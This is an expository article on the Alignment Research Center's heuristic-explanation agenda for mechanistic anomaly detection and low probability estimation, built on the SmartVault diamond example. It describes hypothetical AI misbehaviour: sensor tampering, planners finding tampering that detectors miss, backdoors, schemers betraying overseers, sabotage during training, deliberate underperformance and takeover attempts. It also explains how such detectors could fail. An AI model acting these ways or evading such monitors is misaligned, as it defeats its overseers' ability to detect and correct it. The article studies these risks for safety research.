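# Heuristic explanations of neural networks for detecting anomalies: whether they scale and withstand adversaries

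## What a heuristic explanation is and what counts as an anomaly

A heuristic explanation is a formal account of why a neural network behaves as it does. It is based on the network's own numbers, falls short of a proof, and is meant to be read by a program rather than a person. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, proposed that such explanations could reveal when a network produces a familiar-looking output for an unfamiliar reason. Detecting these cases is called mechanistic anomaly detection. It is uncertain whether anyone can find such explanations for networks of the size now in use, and whether a detector built on them would withstand an adversary.

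### The diamond in the vault

The standard example is a burglary of the SmartVault, an imaginary building from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so an AI system does that. The system is built around a predictor, a neural network that takes in the camera's footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the system carried out those actions. The system searches through many candidate sequences, scores the predicted footage with a second model that imitates human ratings, and executes a sequence that scores well.

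Some action sequences score well for the wrong reason. One might let a thief leave with the diamond and put a fake on the pedestal, and another might interfere with the camera. In both cases, the person watching still sees a diamond. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible but do not want to rely on them. A good enough planner may get around any fixed set of sensors, and the owner is already in a bad position if he has to keep adding cameras to guard against his own security system.

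The predictor, though, correctly predicts what a camera will show after somebody has tampered with it, so its computation has to reflect the tampering somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting that information out. The obvious method is to add a second output, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, using cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would fit those labels perfectly. One translates the predictor's internal state into an answer, and the other computes what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ when a person would not notice the tampering, and it is not obvious which reporter training would produce.

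Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written by Paul Christiano, takes a different approach. The method starts with cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe, looks for an explanation of why the predictor's output shows a diamond in those cases, and then checks whether the same explanation holds on a new input. The output needs explaining because a diamond on camera is a pattern of millions of pixels, consistent from several angles and steady over time. If the predictor simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so one frame matches the next.

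Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The frames still match, but only because the robber looked at the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even if the replica were correct to the last atom, the frames would match for a different reason than before. Atoms in a diamond ordinarily stay put because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, whereas in the robbery a very large disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. Christiano suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, we may as well say that nobody stole it.

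### Proofs, readable descriptions and heuristic explanations

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from those weights on a particular input. The input distribution describes which inputs occur and how often. An explanation of why the predictor shows diamonds should exist in terms of the weights and the input distribution, because once training is over the weights alone determine what the network does. For this reason, Christiano sets aside the explanation that training rewarded accurate predictions and the real vault had a diamond in it.

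An explanation could take the form of a proof. ARC's researchers like the precision of proofs but think them hopeless for large networks, and their *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why. A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term, and the proof must assume the worst about each term, so the guarantee gets looser. Take an image classifier in which one neuron responds to curves and feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. To guarantee anything about the later neuron, one would have to prove that no "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere cancels the signal. People who study such circuits assume there is none until somebody points one out.

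Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, usually aims for a description that a person can read. But the structure in a trained network may be too complicated for any person to understand. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* noted in 2024 that existing techniques also rely on strong assumptions about how networks represent information, such as that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

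A heuristic explanation is formal, like a proof, but it offers no certainty and may be as large and as hard for humans to understand as the network itself. An algorithm uses it to estimate, for example, how often the network will fail. The estimate assumes no structure beyond what the explanation describes, and it changes when someone points out more. Unlike a valid proof, which settles its question, a heuristic explanation deserves only as much trust as the search for overlooked structure that went into it.

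### The presumption of independence

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state the core of the assumption of "no structure until shown otherwise" precisely. For two quantities X and Y whose relationship is unknown, they estimate the average of the product as the product of the averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], and revise the estimate if they find a connection.

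The leading example comes from number theory. A number near 10,000 is prime with a probability of about one in nine. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with a probability of roughly one in a hundred, so there should be about one such pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, a difference that chance can produce. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, but there it is completely wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Somebody had to notice this, since nothing in the original calculation showed it. For x and x + 2, the known corrections are smaller and raise the long-run estimate by about 30%.

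In a neural network, this can take far less computation than sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the failures. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a failure that occurs only when three independent conditions hold at once. Each condition holds on one input in a million, so the failure has a probability of 10^-18. Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find one failure, while estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about three million runs.

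The estimate of 10^-18 depends on the three conditions being independent, which in ARC's example is known from the structure of the network. If a single feature of the input triggered all three, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An estimator that merely presumed independence would keep returning 10^-18 until it was given an argument about the shared feature.

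Reasoning of this kind also differs from experiment, as a second example in *Competing with sampling* shows. A network has 2^n possible inputs, each n bits long, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is zero. Someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate, which relies on the network's structure, would be 100/2^n, because it counts the hundred known outputs and draws no conclusion about the others until an explanation connects them. This caution is useful because a network that behaves well on every input people try may behave differently on others. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and an estimator that receives it should return 1. The matching sampling principle is the separate conjecture that estimators of this kind can always match sampling.

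### Mechanistic anomalies

The Alignment Research Center posed the detection problem in general terms. Let f be a function that turns an input into a single number. In the vault example, f runs the predictor and then measures how safe the diamond looks in the predicted footage. On a training set D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the problem is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] is due to the same reasons that f varies on D, and how much is due to new reasons.

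Suppose f averages 0.6 on D and equals 1.0 on x*. If the usual reasons account for 0.38 of the 0.4 difference, the input is unremarkable. If they account for only 0.05, the diamond looks safe for some other reason, and the input is a mechanistic anomaly. Working out how much of the difference the usual reasons account for requires a definition of "reason", which the formula does not provide.

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Mark Xu, Christiano's collaborator on the plan, illustrated ordinary anomaly detection with a factory that makes widgets. The factory measures each widget and discards any that lies several standard deviations from the average, so nobody needs to know in advance what a bad widget looks like. Mechanistic anomaly detection keeps that advantage but applies the test to the network's computation, and each method can flag cases that the other doesn't.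 For example, a network that has learned to add may be given numbers larger than any in its training data. The input is unusual, but if the network adds them by the same procedure, there is no mechanistic anomaly.

For the opposite case, Xu and Filan discussed a system that checks the date before it acts. It behaves well until day 50, when it turns on its makers, but training covers only the first 40 days. An accurate explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the step "this check always comes out true", and on day 50 the check comes out false. The input that day may be unremarkable, but the explanation no longer applies to it. Xu conceded that the same logic could flag a harmless system the first time it reads a date in a new year, so an anomaly in this sense is only a reason for suspicion.

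Language models offer many less dramatic pairs. When a character in a story answers a factual question wrongly, the model may have produced the wrong answer because it lacks the fact, or because it has the fact and represents the character as ignorant or lying. The text can be identical in both cases. Christiano proposed testing detectors on such pairs by giving a detector many examples with one cause and seeing whether it can pick out the examples with the other.

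Later formulations keep this idea but change the details. *Research update* defines an anomaly in terms of loss, the score that training minimises. An input is anomalous if the network gets a low loss on it for a different reason from the one that gives it a low average loss in training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a more practical setting, in which a defender receives a trained network, knows nothing about how it was trained, and has a trusted set of inputs on which it is known to behave normally. The mechanisms the network uses on the trusted set count as normal, and the defender has to recognise outputs produced by any other mechanism. The choice of trusted set is therefore decisive, because a harmless mechanism that it omits also counts as anomalous.

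### The plan of 2022 and its second use

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the same period, divides the work into three steps:

1. Define formally what an explanation is.
2. Find explanations of the behaviours that matter, specific enough to tell a real diamond from a doctored picture of one.
3. Check whether a particular instance of the behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

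Christiano thought all three very difficult, but he expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months. He considered finding explanations the main technical risk because he had no simple argument for why it should be feasible. The task is easier than interpretability in one respect, since any explanation will do, however long and unreadable. But it may also be harder, because an account that satisfies a human expert might not qualify as a formally valid argument.

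The check has proved less tractable than he hoped. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account from 2026, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the agenda that is mostly set aside for now. The staff member writes that nobody has turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he could not begin to spell out how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic. The group is currently concentrating on explaining why networks achieve a low loss, and any test for the "wrong reason" would need that explanation.

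Explanations are also intended for low probability estimation, which does not depend on that check. This means estimating how often a network does something too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an engineering assistant M, a distribution of project descriptions x, and a catastrophe detector C that returns 1 if M's suggestion would cause large-scale harm. The goal is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, even though billions of samples may contain no such case. Suppose C returns 1 only when a suggestion scores too high in 20 separate respects, and someone can identify a feature inside M responsible for each one. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred and the features are independent, the estimate is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40, and it doesn't require finding a catastrophic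 input.

Such a small probability matters because the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Convincing evidence of that date is extremely rare among today's inputs but will be common in 2032. Low probability estimation is also practical to study because its target is a definite number against which researchers can score an estimate, whereas "the diamond is safe" is an informal idea that someone must first translate into mathematics.

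### Three meanings of "adversarial"

A detector may have to withstand pressure from several directions, and writers on the subject use one word for all of them.

An adversarial user may search for an input that makes a fixed network misbehave, perhaps with more computing power than the developers used in their own search for such inputs. If an anomaly detector monitors the network, the input must also produce activations that the detector does not flag.

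The adversary may instead have shaped the network. The usual test case is a backdoor, a change that leaves the network normal on ordinary inputs but makes it misbehave on inputs containing a trigger. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a demanding version of this test, in which the defender commits to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. The defender sees the triggered input, which Christiano expected to make the task radically easier than finding a backdoor that has not been triggered. Cryptographic obfuscation is the extreme case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. Weights scrambled this way would defeat any explanation that starts from the finished network, so the Alignment Research Center wants to follow the training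 process as structure forms. Even without a human attacker, training might produce a network that behaves well only while it is being tested.

The last meaning involves no hostile intent. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a planner that searches for actions with good-looking predicted results. If corrupting the sensors is easier than guarding the diamond, the search will tend to find ways to corrupt them, and if the planner must also satisfy a detector, it will tend to find corruption that the detector misses. Christiano compares this to the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a number a and checks whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime n passes. Nearly all other numbers fail for some a, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who tests random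 numbers will hardly ever meet one, but a search for numbers that pass and also have some property that is rare among primes and common among composites may find mostly Carmichael numbers. Similarly, if a tampering detector misses one case in a million, a planner that examines a billion ways of tampering will find about a thousand that get through.

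## How an explanation would be used to detect anomalies

A detector needs a rule for deciding whether an explanation found on old cases also covers a new one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes such a rule in an appendix to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The rule needs a kind of explanation that ARC cannot yet produce even for very small trained networks, so the only support for or against it comes from arguments and invented examples.

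### The ε rule

The simplest test, checking whether the explanation found on the training set also applies to the new input, is too lenient. A predictor trained on messy data may have many separate reasons for expecting a diamond to stay where it is, and tampering may be one of them. Even if none of the training videos shows a tampered camera, tampering has a small probability on the distribution they came from. A full explanation of the predictor's behaviour would include tampering, so a tampered video would count as normal.

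Christiano's rule therefore works with parts of the explanation:

1. Find an explanation, π, of why the diamond so often appears safe on a clean training set.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the combined probability of tampering and all other bad reasons on that set.
3. Consider every sub-explanation, meaning every way of keeping some of the mechanisms in π and leaving out the rest. Call a sub-explanation plausibly good if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the training set.
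4. Given a new input on which the diamond appears safe, work out how much of that appearance each plausibly good sub-explanation accounts for. The lowest figure is the input's score.

A planner that used the rule would choose plans on which the diamond appears safe and the score is high.

The rule requires only an upper limit, ε, on how often the bad mechanisms together produce the behaviour, without identifying which mechanisms are bad. Careful preparation of the training set is supposed to supply this limit. If the limit is correct, the complete set of good mechanisms accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, so it is one of the candidates in step 3. The rule takes the minimum over the candidates so that the score is zero when tampering alone makes the diamond appear safe, since the good mechanisms then account for none of the appearance.

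Suppose that ε is 0.001 and that the diamond appears safe for four reasons that never overlap, with the probabilities below. The probabilities of the reasons in a plausibly good selection must then add up to at least 0.999.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Probability | Total without this reason | Can a selection leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| A guard comes in and goes out again | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
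| A tremor shakes the pedestal but the diamond stays on it | 0.0999 | 0.9001 | No |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | Yes |

Only two selections qualify, one with all four reasons and one with the first three. On a video with a tremor, both selections contain the relevant reason, so the score is 1. On a tampered video, the selection that leaves out tampering accounts for nothing, so the score is 0. An input that depends on a mechanism missing from π also scores 0, because no selection from π can contain that mechanism.

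With separate reasons like these, the rule amounts to flagging any input that depends on a reason with a probability of ε or less, so the results depend heavily on ε. If ε is 0.00005, no selection can leave out tampering, so the detector misses it. If ε is 0.1, a selection can leave out the tremor, so the detector flags one ordinary video in ten.

The rule also fails when there are many harmless reasons and each is rare. Suppose 2,000 reasons are equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.0005, and ε is still 0.001. A selection can omit any one or two of them and still reach 0.999. Every ordinary video depends on a reason that some such selection omits, so the detector flags them all. In Christiano's illustration, ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, the tendency of things to stay where they were. If the diamond stays put because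 of kind number 79,927,168, the rule cannot distinguish that from tampering.

Christiano considered these errors mild and suggested two remedies. The first is to lower ε. At 0.0004, no selection could omit any of the 2,000 reasons, but tampering would have to make up less than that fraction of the training set. The second is to have the AI produce a range of plans that rely on each reason about as often as usual. If 2,000 plans rely on the 2,000 reasons once each, a selection that omits two reasons still accounts for 1,998 of the plans, or 99.9%, but it would account for none of them if the AI tampered every time.

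In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu made a related argument about an AI that misbehaves on perhaps one in a trillion inputs from the same source as its training data. A detector could flag every mechanism that does not occur in a million clean examples. Xu thought false alarms would then occur on roughly one input in a million, since a harmless mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared. This is right for any single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms can together be common. If a billion harmless mechanisms are equally likely, a million examples cover at most a thousandth of them, and the detector would flag about 99.9% of ordinary inputs. Xu proposed handling false alarms by collecting more data and retraining, which in this case would take billions of examples.

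### What may count as part of an explanation

The rule also depends on which sub-explanations it allows. Christiano wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, not training a classifier that can arbitrarily label individual cases good or bad.

Suppose the rule allowed the sub-explanation "the diamond rested on a stable pedestal, except in the video recorded at 3:14 this afternoon". It accounts for the whole training set, so it is plausibly good, but accounts for none of the new video. Anyone could write an exception like this for any input, so every input would score zero. This fails when a selection can leave out only whole mechanisms. Leaving out the tremor to exclude one video also excludes a tenth of the training set, and the total falls below 1 − ε.

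The mechanisms in real networks interact, so how much one contributes to an effect may depend on what the others are doing. In late 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into using explanations to divide an effect among interacting mechanisms. The researchers had started with backdoored networks simple enough that the spread of their output on clean data could be predicted from variances and covariances, which measure how much quantities vary and how far they vary together.

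One reader of the proposal worried that the predictor's concepts might not match ours. What looks like object permanence could be a group of circuits that behaves like it on the training set but keeps predicting stable diamonds during an ingenious robbery. The same explanation would then cover both the training set and the robbery. Christiano replied that this would be harmless if some other plausibly good sub-explanation covered the training set but failed on the robbery, because the rule uses the lowest figure across sub-explanations. He could not think of a robbery that every such sub-explanation would cover, and he asked readers to try to construct one.

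Another reader thought no such counterexample was possible, because if "the predictor knows the diamond is unsafe" just means that the usual explanation fails, the method succeeds by definition. Christiano answered that one could look for a network that follows a complex plan to tamper with the sensors when no heuristic argument separates the plan from normal behaviour. He said such a network would refute the approach whatever "know" means. In every case he knew of where an output clearly had two mechanisms, an efficient algorithm could tell them apart. One such case, from Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is the Fermat test, which both primes and Carmichael numbers pass. He admitted that searching for a counterexample is hard without a formal definition of a heuristic argument.

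### An honest defence that looks anomalous

Christiano was much more concerned that the detector may "work too well" and raise false alarms on new kinds of good behaviour. Suppose the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or because somebody tampers with the sensors, and suppose the training set contains no robberies. The ε rule can probably distinguish the tampering from the defence, as it should, but it may also distinguish the defence from the training days, when nobody tried to steal the diamond. A mechanism that hardly ever operates in training is either missing from π or rare enough to leave out, so the defence would score as badly as the tampering.

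Vaniver, a commenter on Alignment Research Center's proposal, thought that most of the important cases would resemble a new cancer drug, which cannot cure a patient for the normal reason because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that we want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but the patient need not remain healthy for the normal reason. The method would therefore have to accept a new cause of the patient's health while rejecting a new cause of the camera image.

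False alarms matter less in some uses than in others. Overseers who fear that an AI will turn on them can respond to each alarm with slower, more careful oversight, and an unnecessary review wastes only time. Christiano also thought that an AI confined to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable. It could protect the diamond in ways no human understands, as long as the diamond kept appearing on camera for the same reason. But an AI that has to act in a new situation, as the vault's guardian does in a robbery, needs a detector that can recognise legitimate novelty.

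David Matolcsi, who worked on the agenda at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts that anyone can build one. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond, and nothing like this happened in training. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place before leaving the vault. He finds it hard to believe that a definition of "the usual reason" could include this episode and still exclude tampering.

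His colleagues agreed that a detector working only from examples would raise some such false alarms. They expected only something outlandish to trigger one, while he suspected that a robber with an unfamiliar drill would be enough. He was not sure they really disagreed, because neither side had an algorithm whose behaviour they could predict. An ARC researcher who replied to him in 2025 named false alarms as one of the weightiest objections, but added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could overcome them.

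### Two sensors with a common cause

Christiano's proposed remedy requires at least two sensors. He saw no way to fix the problem with only a camera. The absence of a robber causes the diamond to be safe, which in turn causes the picture, but the picture alone does not single out the diamond's safety as the cause that matters.

Suppose the diamond also sits on a pressure plate. If nobody comes, or if the AI fights off a robber, the camera and the plate both read normally because the diamond is safe. If a robber fakes normal readings on both sensors, the diamond's safety is no longer the common cause of those readings. The detector should therefore look for the nearest common cause of the two readings and check whether it is the same as in training.

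The revised rule applies the ε test to the agreement between the sensors. A plausibly good sub-explanation must account for at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour in which both sensors read normally. The detector looks for the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the sensors' agreement on the new input. That sub-explanation must also account for each reading separately on that input.

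When a robber tampers with both sensors, a sub-explanation can keep the links from tampering to the camera and to the plate but leave out the link that makes the two readings vary together. It then accounts for each reading but not for their agreement, so the detector flags the input. With an honest defence, a sub-explanation can account for the separate readings only by including the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. To account for the training set, it must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors. With both links, it accounts for the agreement, so the detector does not flag the input.

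Christiano also suggested a toy problem with the same structure, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In this game, a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. The grid is 100 by 100 cells, with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In training, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed over both. An agent that can insert gliders at the edge could send two, timed to produce the same readings. A detector should detect that the readings no longer share a cause.

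Christiano only sketched the two-sensor remedy. He thought it looked plausible for simple explanations built from variances and covariances, but whether it works in general depends on how explanations divide up an effect, which ARC had not settled. He had mostly set the remedy aside by the time he published it.

### The fragility of sensor tampering

By the time Matolcsi worked at ARC, the group had another proposal for separating tampering from honest surprises, based on whether the cameras still agree when only half of the AI's plan is carried out. If the plan was to defend the diamond honestly, deleting half of the AI's actions might remove the one that locked the door. The robber may then get away with the diamond, and all the cameras will show an empty pedestal. If the plan was to doctor the cameras, deleting half of the actions may leave one camera doctored and another untouched, so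 that one shows a diamond and the other does not.

With a predictor like the one in the SmartVault, the test would feed in subsets of the proposed actions and look for any subset on which the predicted camera feeds disagree. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and might sometimes be useful, but he sees several gaps in it.

Matolcsi does not see what it has to do with heuristic explanations. If the AI wrote its plans in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again. If it wrote them in a code that people cannot read, crude deletions or random noise added to the AI's activations might still reveal something. He considers such experiments very promising, but they do not need a theory of explanation. He is less worried about the number of subsets. A plan with 100 actions has about 10^30 subsets, but he expects that an efficient search could avoid trying them all.

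A more serious gap appears if the AI hires people to doctor the cameras. Taking only half of the actions needed to hire them will probably result in either nobody being hired or a crew that does the whole job, and the picture is coherent in both cases. ARC's response, as Matolcsi understood it, was to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. An explanation of the good-looking picture would contain a separate step for the crew doctoring each camera, and removing either step leaves the cameras in conflict. The two-sensor remedy also works by removing a link from an explanation. But an explanation of an honest defence also contains steps such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi does not know whether the picture stays coherent without that one. He says that he may have misunderstood the proposal and that a better version may exist.

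The test can also flag an honest AI. Suppose the robber, rather than the AI, tries to doctor the cameras, and the AI protects the diamond and every camera. If half of the AI's actions are deleted, it protects only some of the cameras and the robber doctors the others. The predicted picture is then incoherent, so the test flags the AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

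### A betrayal for the usual reason

Christiano hoped that the same method would catch a schemer, or deceptively aligned AI, which behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other goal, and turns on its overseers once it can gain by it. Matolcsi objects that the betrayal might not be anomalous, because a schemer always acts for the same reason. It takes whatever action best serves its long-term power, both when it cooperates in training and when it later betrays its overseers.

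ARC has given two replies. The first is Xu's argument that the betrayal by the AI that waits for day 50 breaks a step in the explanation of its earlier good behaviour. The second is Christiano's, that a different mechanism can explain why a network's outputs vary even when the same parts of the network are at work. He imagined a network that wants as many paperclips made as possible, and that predicts videos accurately because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. In training, its predictions differ from one video to the next because its beliefs about the videos differ, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it starts giving false answers to assist a robot rebellion, the differences come from its strategy.

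In the interview with Xu, Filan questioned how general the description of a mechanism can be. A robot in charge of the Russian army when part of that army mutinies faces a problem it has never considered, and someone learning chess has to start thinking about tempo and position. Both can be described as reasoning as they did before, but only in very general terms. The same description would also fit an AI that has always been waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection".

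The ε rule alone cannot determine whether the detector flags a betrayal, because it starts from an explanation already divided into mechanisms. If π contains one mechanism by which the AI cooperates when it sees an advantage in doing so, and another by which it betrays when that seems advantageous, a selection can omit the second, and the detector flags the betrayal. But if a single mechanism in π makes the AI do whatever is to its advantage, no selection can omit it, so the betrayal gets a perfect score and is not flagged. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed that a right division must exist, though he does not claim that it is impossible.

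He also points out that a schemer may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training. The rule tolerates such acts if they account for less than ε of the good-looking behaviour and π lists them separately. But whoever chooses ε has to put an upper limit on how often sabotage went unnoticed.

Christiano suggested responding to an alarm by shutting the system down and retraining it on the case that set off the alarm. A commenter objected that repeated retraining would select for systems that do not set off the detector. Christiano replied that the retraining would use verdicts from a slow, trusted process, such as a very extensive human evaluation, and that a model that learns quickly would need only a few such corrections. He accepted that this approach would not be enough if the shutdown itself could cause a catastrophe, or if people had no reliable way to judge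 the flagged case.

### Safe distillation

Because anomalies are so hard to define, ARC often worked on a simpler problem, safe distillation, in which the definition is given. Developers train a fast model, U, which people do not trust, to give the same answers as a slow model, T, which they do, in much less time. If each question has a single right answer, yes or no, an anomaly is any case in which U and T disagree. The detector has to recognise these cases in about the time U takes to run, so it cannot run T and compare the answers.

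This could be possible in principle. U has learned to solve the same problems as T, so the information needed to predict T's answer should be somewhere inside U, even when U gives a different answer on purpose. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC thinks it must be able to solve safe distillation before it can solve the general problem.

Matolcsi objects that T makes the question precise without helping to answer it. As far as he could tell, the plan was to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T, and to use them to predict what T would answer. He asks how this would work in chess if U were a strong chess-playing network and T were minimax, a procedure that finds the best move by following every possible line of play, which takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move, but he cannot imagine which step of minimax would correspond to an activation in U. If U began to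 play badly on purpose, there would be no matching parts from which to predict minimax's move.

He is hardly more hopeful about realistic cases. T might be a language model that reasons at length in writing, looks things up on the web and asks people for advice, while U answers immediately. An explanation of why they agree would have to include facts about what is on the web, which are empirical regularities that nobody can derive from U's weights.

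Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, has since given an answer about chess that avoids the comparison with minimax. In the discussion of his *Returning to ARC* (2026), he wrote that an explanation of a chess network should make it possible to estimate how often the network will beat a particular opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. The estimate will be lower in positions where the network does not try to win, because the explanation has to capture whatever makes trying effective. Nobody would have to identify the part of the network that does the trying, but the estimate also requires an explanation of the opponent.

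Christiano would treat a takeover attempt in the same way. The estimator would estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, and this probability should jump when the model begins its attempt. This avoids having to define the usual reason for good behaviour. However, it fails if the model can take over in a way that an investigation would not uncover, which leaves the investigators in the same position as the owner watching the vault on camera. Christiano acknowledged that such cases require a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations. He has ideas about how to define a diamond as the cause of certain regularities, but calls them "far from a complete story".

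### The detection step in 2026

Little of ARC's recent work has gone into this problem. In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around outperforming sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as more concrete than ARC's earlier goals and more directly tied to useful applications. A footnote to *Returning to ARC* says that Christiano and his colleagues have not spent much time lately on how to define a training objective by the causes of what people observe. He still believes that explanations would help with this, but expects the main bottleneck to be finding any explanations at all.

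Someone outside that programme could still work on the missing mathematics. *MAD Agenda*, a personal research note, aims to propose conjectures whose proof or refutation would be progress on mechanistic anomaly detection.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the personal views of Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. The main plan it describes is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. This requires a mathematically defined function that scores outcomes, even if the function is too slow for practical use, though it does not require a detector. Winer thinks a working detector would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its designers did not intend. But he writes that the idea of using a detector still has no well-defined conjecture or serious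 evidence behind it.

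## Mathematical attempts to define a heuristic explanation

To define heuristic explanations mathematically, ARC wants an algorithm G that takes a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate of Y, written G(Y | Π). With no arguments, G should estimate that a trained network's loss is as high as that of a network with random weights. Researchers would look for arguments that lower the estimate of the network's average loss to its true value, then use the same arguments to estimate the loss on a single new input. If the network gets a low loss on that input but G returns a high estimate, the arguments do not explain what the network did, and the input is an anomaly. Nobody has found a G that can do this for realistic networks, and much of the work has gone into specifying the properties it would need.

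### Heuristic estimators

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano and colleagues call such an algorithm a heuristic estimator and model it on a proof verifier. A proof verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict unless the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments. It takes a set of arguments because a later one can overturn an earlier one. Neither program searches for arguments.

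Twin primes, pairs of primes x and x + 2, show how the estimates should change as arguments are added. About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, so the starting estimate is N/(ln N)² pairs. If x is odd then so is x + 2, which doubles the estimate. The prime 3 never divides both numbers, so it is more likely to divide one of them than if they were independent, which cuts the estimate by a quarter. The same argument cuts it by a sixteenth for 5 and by a thirty-sixth for 7. The multiplier goes from 2 to 1.5, 1.41 and 1.37, and settles at about 1.32 once every prime is included. A good estimator should follow these steps and then stay near 1.32.

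The estimator would also give a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs of primes, because it treats the pairs as independent of each other. It would be just as certain that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x, until it took into account that one of the two is always even. Its probabilities therefore don't include the risk that it has overlooked a connection between the numbers.

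Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone with a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X from falling below 0, whatever other arguments are present.
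- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. This does not prove that the properties conflict, and two of them, on irrelevant arguments and on independence, are still informal. But each of the obvious candidates lacks at least one property. For example, an estimator that uses only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint respects proofs but is not linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimate is 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

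Another candidate estimates how often a circuit of logic gates outputs 1 on random inputs. The crudest version treats the inputs to every gate as independent. For one small circuit with three inputs, it estimates 30/64 (about 0.47) instead of the correct 0.25, because two of the gates share an input. A better version takes advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

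An example with three events shows how this can happen. Suppose each has a probability of 0.3 and no two ever occur together, so each pair has a covariance of −0.09. A natural extension of the presumption of independence sets the third cumulant to zero, which assumes no three-way relationship beyond the pairwise ones. It estimates the probability that all three occur as 0.3³ − 3 × 0.3 × 0.09 = −0.054. The correct probability is 0, and it is easy to prove that a probability can't be negative, so the estimator has failed to respect a proof.

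Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), found estimators for Boolean circuits that satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs but still behave unreasonably.

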